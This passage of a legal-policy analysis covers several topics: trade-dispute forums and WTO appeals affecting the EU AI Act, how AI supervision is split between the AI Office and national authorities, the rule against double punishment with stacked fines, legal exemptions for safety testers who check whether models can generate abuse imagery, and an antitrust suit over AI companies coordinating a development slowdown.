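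For the company, the German court is the best choice because only that court can cancel the demand. A trade ruling might arrive years later and give the company no compensation. If the British government objects to the AI Act's inspection powers in general, the trade tribunal is the better choice. The EU–UK agreement limits forum shopping. If a measure breaches substantially equivalent duties in two agreements, the complaining government must choose one forum and normally stay with it.

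If the company were Irish, its government would not have this choice. Under the MOX Plant judgment, Ireland would have to take a dispute with Germany over the AI Act to the Court of Justice.

### The state of WTO appeals

A WTO ruling may also have no effect. The losing side can appeal to the Appellate Body, but all seven seats are vacant, so nobody can hear the appeal and the panel's report doesn't become binding. The EU's diplomatic service dates the loss of guaranteed binding rulings to 11 December 2019 (EEAS, *EU statements made at the regular Dispute Settlement Body meeting*, 2026).

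On 24 November 2026, Colombia proposed, on behalf of 132 members, filling the vacant seats on the WTO's Appellate Body. It was the group's 102nd attempt, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The United States refused again, arguing that the Appellate Body had created rights and obligations that members never agreed to, and said it had identified 56 examples between 2000 and 2019. Even so, in February it appealed a panel ruling on American tax credits to the vacant body (Kanth, 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*).

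Some members have agreed to send appeals to arbitrators instead. Nation News' *Barbados joins temporary mechanism designed to resolve trade disputes* described Barbados as the 60th WTO member to join this interim arrangement. Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement by WTO Members participating in the MPIA* (2026) lists the EU, the United Kingdom, China, Japan and Singapore as participants, but not the United States. A British complaint about the AI Act could therefore end in a binding ruling. If the United States brought the complaint, the losing side could block the ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which Sumana and Van den Bossche (2025), in *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, expected to stay inoperative for years.

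### Which regulator supervises which system

In the EU, the AI Omnibus divides supervision of AI systems between the AI Office and national authorities. The AI Office alone supervises two kinds of system. One is a system built on a general-purpose model by the model's developer or by another company in the same corporate group. The other is a system that is, or is part of, a "very large" online platform or search engine, meaning one with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

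The first group has exceptions for regulated products, critical infrastructure, the administration of justice, and certain systems from police forces, border authorities and financial institutions. National authorities supervise these exceptions and most other systems.

| System | Who supervises it under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| A chatbot built by the developer of the underlying model | AI Office |
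| An AI assistant inside a very large search engine | AI Office |
| X-ray software built on another firm's model | National authority |
| A power-grid safety system built by the developer of the underlying model | National authority |

Which regulator is responsible depends on the company as well as the system. If an unrelated employer uses the chatbot to rank job applicants, the AI Office supervises the developer and a national authority supervises the employer. The Commission also supervises the general-purpose model on which the X-ray software is built. If a fault in that model caused the software to fail, two regulators might investigate.

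A national authority that suspects a breach in a system that the AI Office supervises can't impose a fine itself. It can ask the office to act, and the office must answer within four months.

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services, already requires large platforms to assess the risks their services pose to society, reduce those risks and pay for an outside audit. The preamble to the AI Omnibus makes these steps the "first point of entry" for assessing AI on such platforms. The Commission enforces the DSA against these platforms, so it can start from an existing assessment instead of asking for a second one about the same feed or search engine. Its DSA staff may ask the AI Office for an opinion.

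This arrangement gives a platform limited protection, because the AI Office can still investigate it afterwards and fine it for breaking the AI Act, even if its DSA audit found nothing wrong. Under the preamble, officials may use information from one procedure in the other only if the company agrees. This protects the company's right to defend itself, but a company that refuses may have to answer the same question twice.

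### The duty to cooperate

Regulators often have to apply a law that another authority enforces. In 2019 Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, ordered Meta to stop combining Facebook users' data with data from its other services and outside websites without their consent. It reasoned that Meta was abusing its market power, partly because the practice violated the GDPR. Meta replied that only data-protection authorities could decide whether the practice violated the GDPR.

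The Court of Justice disagreed in *Meta v. Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21) in July 2023. A competition authority may find a breach of the GDPR if it needs to do so to establish an abuse. But the EU treaties require authorities to cooperate sincerely, and from this the Court derived a procedure:

1. The competition authority checks whether a data-protection authority or the Court has already ruled on the conduct or on similar conduct.
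2. If so, it may not contradict that ruling on the GDPR, though it may draw its own conclusions about competition.
3. If it has doubts, or a data-protection authority is already investigating, it must consult that authority and may have to wait for its decision.
4. If the data-protection authority does not object or answer within a reasonable time, the competition authority may continue.

The judgment concerned competition law, but the duty it relied on binds all public authorities in the EU. So an AI regulator checking whether the X-ray company had lawfully used patients' ethnic origin to test for bias should follow much the same steps. These steps make it less likely that two regulators will interpret the GDPR differently, but they don't stop both from punishing the company.

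### The right not to be punished twice

Ne bis in idem is the right not to be tried or punished twice for the same conduct. Article 50 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees it in criminal proceedings. Courts also apply it to administrative fines when the kind of offence and the severity of the penalty make them criminal in nature. The largest fines under the AI Act almost certainly count as criminal under this test.

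The leading case is *bpost SA v Autorité belge de la concurrence* (2022). In 2010 the Belgian postal company bpost changed its discounts so that firms collecting mail from many senders paid more. The postal regulator fined it €2.3 million in July 2011 for discrimination. In December 2012 the competition authority fined it about €37.4 million for abusing its dominant position with the same discounts. A court later annulled the first fine because the discounts were not discriminatory, and bpost argued that this acquittal ruled out the second fine.

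The Court of Justice held that the right applies if there is a final decision on the merits (*bis*) and the second case concerns the same facts (*idem*). The facts must be identical, not merely similar, but the two laws may protect different interests. In competition cases, the Court had previously required the interest to be the same as well.

The Court then allowed exceptions. A second authority may punish the same conduct under these conditions:

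- The two laws pursue different, complementary aims.
- Clear rules let the company predict that both laws may apply and that the authorities will coordinate.
- The authorities coordinate in practice and act at around the same time.
- The penalties together match the seriousness of the conduct.

The Court saw signs that the gap of almost 17 months between the two Belgian decisions was short enough, but it left the final assessment to the Belgian court. If the conditions are not met, the second authority violates the right merely by bringing its case.

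*Nordzucker*, decided the same day, concerned two authorities enforcing the same law in different countries. Germany had fined the sugar producer Südzucker €195.5 million for taking part in a cartel, in a decision that mentioned a telephone call about the Austrian market. Austria then sought a fine based partly on that call. According to the Court's press release, *Duplication of proceedings and penalties of a criminal nature in competition law* (2022), Austria could proceed only if the German decision had not already covered the cartel's effects in Austria. By the same reasoning, France and Spain could each fine an AI company for harm to their own residents, but Spain could not punish it again for harm that a final French decision had already covered.

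The right not to be tried or punished twice for the same offence (ne bis in idem) also matters for the AI Act's newest ban, which has applied since 2 December 2026 to systems that create realistic nude images of people without their consent. The same conduct can be a crime under national law. The Omnibus still allows prosecution, but its preamble restates member states' duty to respect ne bis in idem if the AI Act penalty is also criminal in nature.

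The protection has two large gaps. It begins only with a final decision, and *Ne Bis in Idem* (Harrison, Zdzieborska and Wise, 2022) objects that this still leaves companies with the burden of parallel investigations. It also covers only decisions made within the EU, so a company fined in California can still be fined in the EU for the same conduct.

### Three fines for one act

Suppose a social network has a worldwide annual turnover of €10 billion and 60 million users in the EU. It uses AI to guess these users' sexual orientation from their photos, and then shows them advertisements based on the guesses. The AI Act bans this kind of biometric classification. The GDPR restricts the use of such sensitive data, and the DSA forbids platforms from using it to target advertising. For a company this large, all three laws set the maximum fine as a percentage of that turnover.

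| Law | Regulator | Maximum rate | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | AI Office | 7% | €700 million |
| DSA | European Commission | 6% | €600 million |
| GDPR | National data-protection authority | 4% | €400 million |
| Total | | 17% | €1.7 billion |

If the breach involved an ordinary duty instead of a ban, the maximum fine under the AI Act would be 3 per cent, or €300 million, and the total would be €1.3 billion.

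The proportionality rule requires each authority to consider the penalties others have already imposed, but it does not set a lower cap on fines. Suppose the data-protection authority fines the network €300 million and the decision becomes final. Considered separately, the AI Act breach might deserve €400 million and the DSA breach €300 million, bringing the total to €1 billion. If the conduct as a whole deserves only €700 million, the two later fines should total about €400 million.

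The authorities have no formula for arriving at the €700 million. The Belgian competition authority took bpost's first fine into account and still imposed one 16 times as large, and the Court held that the difference in size did not by itself make the total disproportionate. Under the Omnibus's preamble, authorities should count earlier fines that are final, but Article 99(7) of the AI Act also covers fines that other authorities have "already" applied for the same activity. On that wording, the AI Office should consider the data-protection fine even while the network is appealing it.

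The network might also try to avoid a second fine altogether by arguing that the AI Act's ban and the GDPR's restriction have the same aim, to stop companies from exposing sensitive facts about people. If a court agreed, the exception in *bpost* would not apply. The Commission would probably answer that the AI Act controls which systems companies may build and use, while the GDPR controls what they do with personal data. That answer is plausible for most of the AI Act but weaker for this ban, because the two rules protect the same users from nearly the same harm.

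The network could also argue that the AI Office acted too late. If the Office opened an uncoordinated case four years after the data-protection decision became final, the network could escape the Office's fine entirely, saving up to €700 million in this example.

Even then, no single court would necessarily review the total. The EU courts can cancel, reduce or increase the AI Office's fine, but an appeal against the GDPR fine starts in a national court.

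### Whether several regulators are better than one

Forum shopping makes the law less predictable. Koskenniemi reports that critics of fragmentation list it alongside conflicting case law and the loss of legal security. Companies also forum shop under the GDPR, where the authority in the country of a company's main EU office leads most cross-border cases, so a company can influence who supervises it by choosing where to put that office. Dealing with several regulators also costs a company more than dealing with one. Ashurst's *What's up with AI and the EU Digital Framework?*, summarising the study by Graux and colleagues, warns of overlapping investigations and repeated requests for the same information.

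But a second regulator is useful when the first is slow. Ireland's data-protection authority received complaints about Meta's legal basis for personalised advertising in 2018 but did not fine the company until January 2023. The Bundeskartellamt had acted against Meta's use of data almost four years earlier. In the MOX Plant case, Ireland never got a decision on pollution, partly because only one court was allowed to hear the dispute.

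These examples are a stronger argument for letting several authorities investigate than for letting each impose a full fine. The rules in *bpost* roughly follow that distinction. They would work better if authorities also had to share evidence early, with safeguards for the company's defence, because most of the duplicated work comes before any final decision.

For large platforms, the Omnibus instead concentrates power in the Commission, which includes the AI Office and also enforces the DSA. This should make coordination easier, but it leaves fewer independent checks. Ashurst described "fierce pressure from the Trump administration" over EU digital rules that restrict American technology companies. If the Commission gave in and took no action against the social network, authorities in the network's home country could still enforce the GDPR and the DSA's ban on targeted advertising, but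 no national authority could enforce the AI Act against it.

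## Exemptions for safety work that other laws forbid

Some safety work is illegal, and the techniques described so far rarely help a company that wants to do it. A judge can't read an exception into a clear criminal prohibition, and a regulator can't permit what a statute forbids. But the legislature can pass an exemption, which is a rule that a prohibition doesn't apply to certain people or purposes. For example, Article 4a of the AI Act lets companies use racial data to test for bias.

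Exemptions take several forms. A defence leaves the act a crime, but an accused person who proves certain facts avoids conviction. A safe harbour protects anyone who meets published conditions, with no need to apply. With a licence, an authority gives a named person permission in advance. An immunity blocks the prosecution or lawsuit itself. For instance, BillTrack50's *Safe Cloud Storage Act* (2025) describes a US bill that would bar criminal charges and civil claims against approved cloud companies that store child sexual abuse material for the police. The Senate passed the bill in May 2026 and sent it to the House.

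The form of the exemption matters to engineers because those who have only a defence may still face arrest and a trial, while those with a licence know beforehand that their work is lawful.

### Testing whether a model can produce abuse images

The AI Act's newest ban, on non-consensual nude images, also covers AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material. According to the preamble to the AI Omnibus, the ban applies to systems intended to produce such material and to systems that could foreseeably and repeatedly produce it because their providers lack adequate safeguards. Adequate safeguards must match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the risk. The most direct evidence that safeguards work would come from testing the model, but a tester who produced an image might have committed a serious crime.

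This is a broad conflict, because criminal law works against the AI Act's aim. A company can still obey both laws, since the Act doesn't expressly require it to test by generating child sexual abuse material. *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, says that most companies have had to rely on "indirect and imperfect methods". The conflict would become strict if a legislature made direct testing compulsory and left the criminal law unchanged.

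The European Parliament and Council addressed this problem in recital 13 of the Omnibus. They stated that the AI Act's ban should not prevent anyone from using a system where a "without right" defence applies under national law, and gave legitimate testing for compliance with the ban as an example. The phrase comes from a 2011 EU directive on child sexual abuse, which allows but doesn't require member states to provide such a defence, for instance for scientific purposes. The recital therefore keeps the AI Act from adding a second prohibition, but a tester in a country without a suitable defence could still go to prison.

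Germany's criminal code, for example, exempts people who possess such material only to carry out professional duties, but it does not exempt producing it. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026), a study of German law, concludes that developers, researchers and company representatives can be criminally liable for a model's output. The study interprets statutes, so it can't show how prosecutors would treat a careful safety team. Even so, few company lawyers would approve testing in the hope that prosecutors would be lenient. So a company might be free to test its model in one member state but not in another, although the AI Act's ban is the same in both.

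### Authorised testers in the United Kingdom

In the United Kingdom, section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, lets the Secretary of State make regulations that give authorised testers a defence. The regulations may attach conditions to an authorisation, provide for its withdrawal and create fines for breaches. The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum*, from November 2025, explained that existing law blocked companies from testing or exposed them to significant legal risk, so developers could not tell when their safeguards failed.

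An earlier draft covered only child sexual abuse material. The minister responsible, Lord Hanson, wrote that the new version would also cover extreme pornography, non-consensual intimate images of adults, and models that give advice on grooming (Hanson, 2025, *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*).

AISI slightly overstates the law when it calls creating or possessing child abuse material illegal "in all contexts". The Act also creates an offence, not yet in force, of making or supplying a tool designed to generate such images, and provides a defence for people who act to prevent or investigate crime. An older statute has a similar defence for making the images. A safety tester might use these defences, but only by persuading a court after being charged. An authorisation would remove most of that risk.

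Nobody can get an authorisation yet, because both Houses of Parliament must first approve the regulations, and by early December 2026 there was no sign of any. Even then, AISI expects the government to authorise only a few organisations. A British authorisation would not be a defence in Germany or the United States, so a company with engineers in several countries would have to do this work in Britain.

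### The position in the United States

*How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) reports that no federal law protects people who test whether AI models can produce this material. Arkansas exempts adversarial testing from its own law, but a state cannot exempt anyone from federal criminal law.

The First Amendment gives testers only partial protection. The Stanford researcher Pfefferkorn (2024) explains in *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM* that it covers some AI-generated abuse images but not others, such as faked pornographic images of real teenage girls. A tester cannot be sure beforehand which kind a model will produce.

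Companies can't solve the problem alone. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposed that AI developers promise not to take action against outside researchers who test their models in good faith. Such a promise can cover civil claims but does not bind prosecutors, so the paper also proposed that governments create safe harbours for testing that involves illegal content.

Pfefferkorn told Mithani that a narrow statute would help most. The Justice Department could act sooner by publishing a letter that protects testers, similar to its 2022 announcement that it would not prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. The President could also issue an executive order. But a later administration could withdraw either one, and there is no time limit on prosecuting the main federal offences. A tester who relied on a letter in 2026 could in theory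 face charges in 2036, though a court might well consider that unfair.

### Keeping offenders out of the exemption

The most serious worry about an exemption is that offenders would pose as safety testers. Pfefferkorn suggests protecting only a company's own employees and contractors. The British scheme is stricter because a minister approves each tester. AISI and the Home Office are also designing safeguards against leaks, limits on what testers may do, and protection for their wellbeing.

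Both approaches would exclude most independent researchers, who might find flaws that a company would rather not look for. That seems acceptable in this case, because the images can depict real children and a few supervised teams could do much of the necessary testing.

Some critics think an exemption requires too little of companies. According to Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing*, Rani Govender of the NSPCC, a British children's charity, welcomed the British reform but said that testing should be mandatory. *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, a blog post, supports a change in American law but doubts that xAI has much interest in making its model safer. A duty to test would address both criticisms, but it would create a strict conflict unless the exemption came first. AISI adds that tests before release cannot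 fully prevent misuse, particularly of models that people can download and run themselves.

In Congress, Pfefferkorn has heard the opposite complaint, that protecting testers helps large technology companies that deserve punishment. A well-drafted exemption would cover only the testing, so a company would still be liable for releasing an unsafe model.

### The lawsuit over an AI slowdown

Competition law can also forbid what a company considers safety work. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate in slowing development. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day.

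On 18 September four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for Northern California. They allege that the companies made an illegal agreement that reduces the value of paid AI subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They want to represent paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini across the country.

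The companies did not immediately comment on the suit, but two of their leaders had already discussed the legal risk. Amodei had written that the government should issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman had replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an antitrust exemption before starting work.

The case began as a proposed class action, so a judge would have to approve the class before the four plaintiffs could represent anyone else. Before that stage, defendants in such suits usually ask the judge to dismiss the case. To avoid dismissal, the plaintiffs must allege facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, does not forbid rivals to reach the same decision separately. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes the alleged agreement as public.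 The companies can answer that they expressed a shared opinion and promised each other nothing. Evidence that they had agreed on how much and for how long each would slow down would make the plaintiffs' case much stronger.

### What rivals may do together

If there was an agreement, safety would be a weak defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap bids led to dangerous structures. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety. It said that such an argument might justify an exemption, but that only Congress could grant one.

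EU law is similarly strict, and the EU treaties specifically prohibit agreements that limit "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required.

Many kinds of cooperation remain lawful, however. The table gives the likely result under US law.

| Conduct | Likely result |
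|---|---|
| One company decides by itself to slow down | Lawful |
| Several companies ask Congress to slow them all down | Lawful, because antitrust law generally doesn't cover joint requests to government |
| Companies warn each other about a dangerous flaw | Usually lawful, if they don't share prices or product plans |
| Companies develop a common safety test | Usually lawful, if the process is fair and they don't use the test to exclude rivals |
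| Companies agree not to train larger models for six months | Probably unlawful without an exemption |

Amodei's "safety conversations" could therefore be lawful already if they stayed on subjects such as flaws and tests. They would become risky once the companies discussed when to train or release their next models.

### Whether the government's approval is enough

The Justice Department can send companies a letter saying that it does not intend to challenge a plan, but the letter doesn't bind private plaintiffs such as these subscribers, who can claim three times their losses. If a slowdown made a $20 monthly subscription worth $1 less to each of ten million people, they would lose $120 million in a year and could claim $360 million.

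An informal call from officials would give companies even less protection. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies that had bought up surplus petrol to support its price argued that federal officials had known of the programme and approved of it. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity, because they had not followed the procedure Congress had set for obtaining it.

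Full protection would thus require a statute, and Congress has passed narrow ones before. A 2015 law protected companies that shared information about cyber threats, but it did not permit them to fix prices or exchange plans for future competition. A similar law could cover warnings about dangerous AI behaviour, but it would not cover an agreement on the pace of development, because such an agreement is a plan for future competition.

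Section 708 of the Defense Production Act is a closer model. It gives companies a defence against antitrust claims if they follow a government-sponsored voluntary agreement. The Attorney General must first find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would achieve the agreement's purpose. The government used this section during the COVID-19 pandemic to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment. It is less clear that slowing AI development would count as serving the "national defense", as the section requires.

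### A duty to coordinate and a promise to do so

Amodei's proposal and the other leaders' replies did not follow from a legal duty to coordinate. The companies could obey antitrust law by making no agreement, so they did not face a strict conflict. By contrast, the American appeals court concluded that Chinese law required the vitamin C manufacturers to coordinate their prices.

AI companies could face a strict conflict if a state required them to agree on a joint pause while federal antitrust law forbade the agreement. Even then, American courts allow a state to replace competition with regulation if it does so clearly and actively supervises the companies. A law requiring each developer to stop training for 90 days would avoid the conflict, because every company could obey it without talking to the others.

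A public rule is also the best answer to the fear that an exemption would protect a cartel. Nick Rowley, the plaintiffs' lead attorney, objects to leaving AI safety to "private self-serving agreements" between powerful companies. His worry is reasonable, since a joint slowdown could save the leading companies money and spare them from competing with each other. Supporters of cooperation can reply that a company that slows down alone may lose its customers to less careful rivals. That is a reason to have a common rule, but the companies need not write it. According to Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs say they do not object if the companies ask Congress, the White House or an agency to regulate AI. A public rule would also bind developers that refused to join a voluntary agreement.

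If Congress preferred an exemption, it could borrow conditions from Section 708. Under that section, federal officials oversee the companies' meetings, transcripts record what the companies say, and each agreement expires unless the government renews it. Congress could also exclude discussions of prices or customers from the exemption. The exemption would protect the companies only from American antitrust law, so the European Commission could still fine them for the same agreement if it affected competition in Europe.
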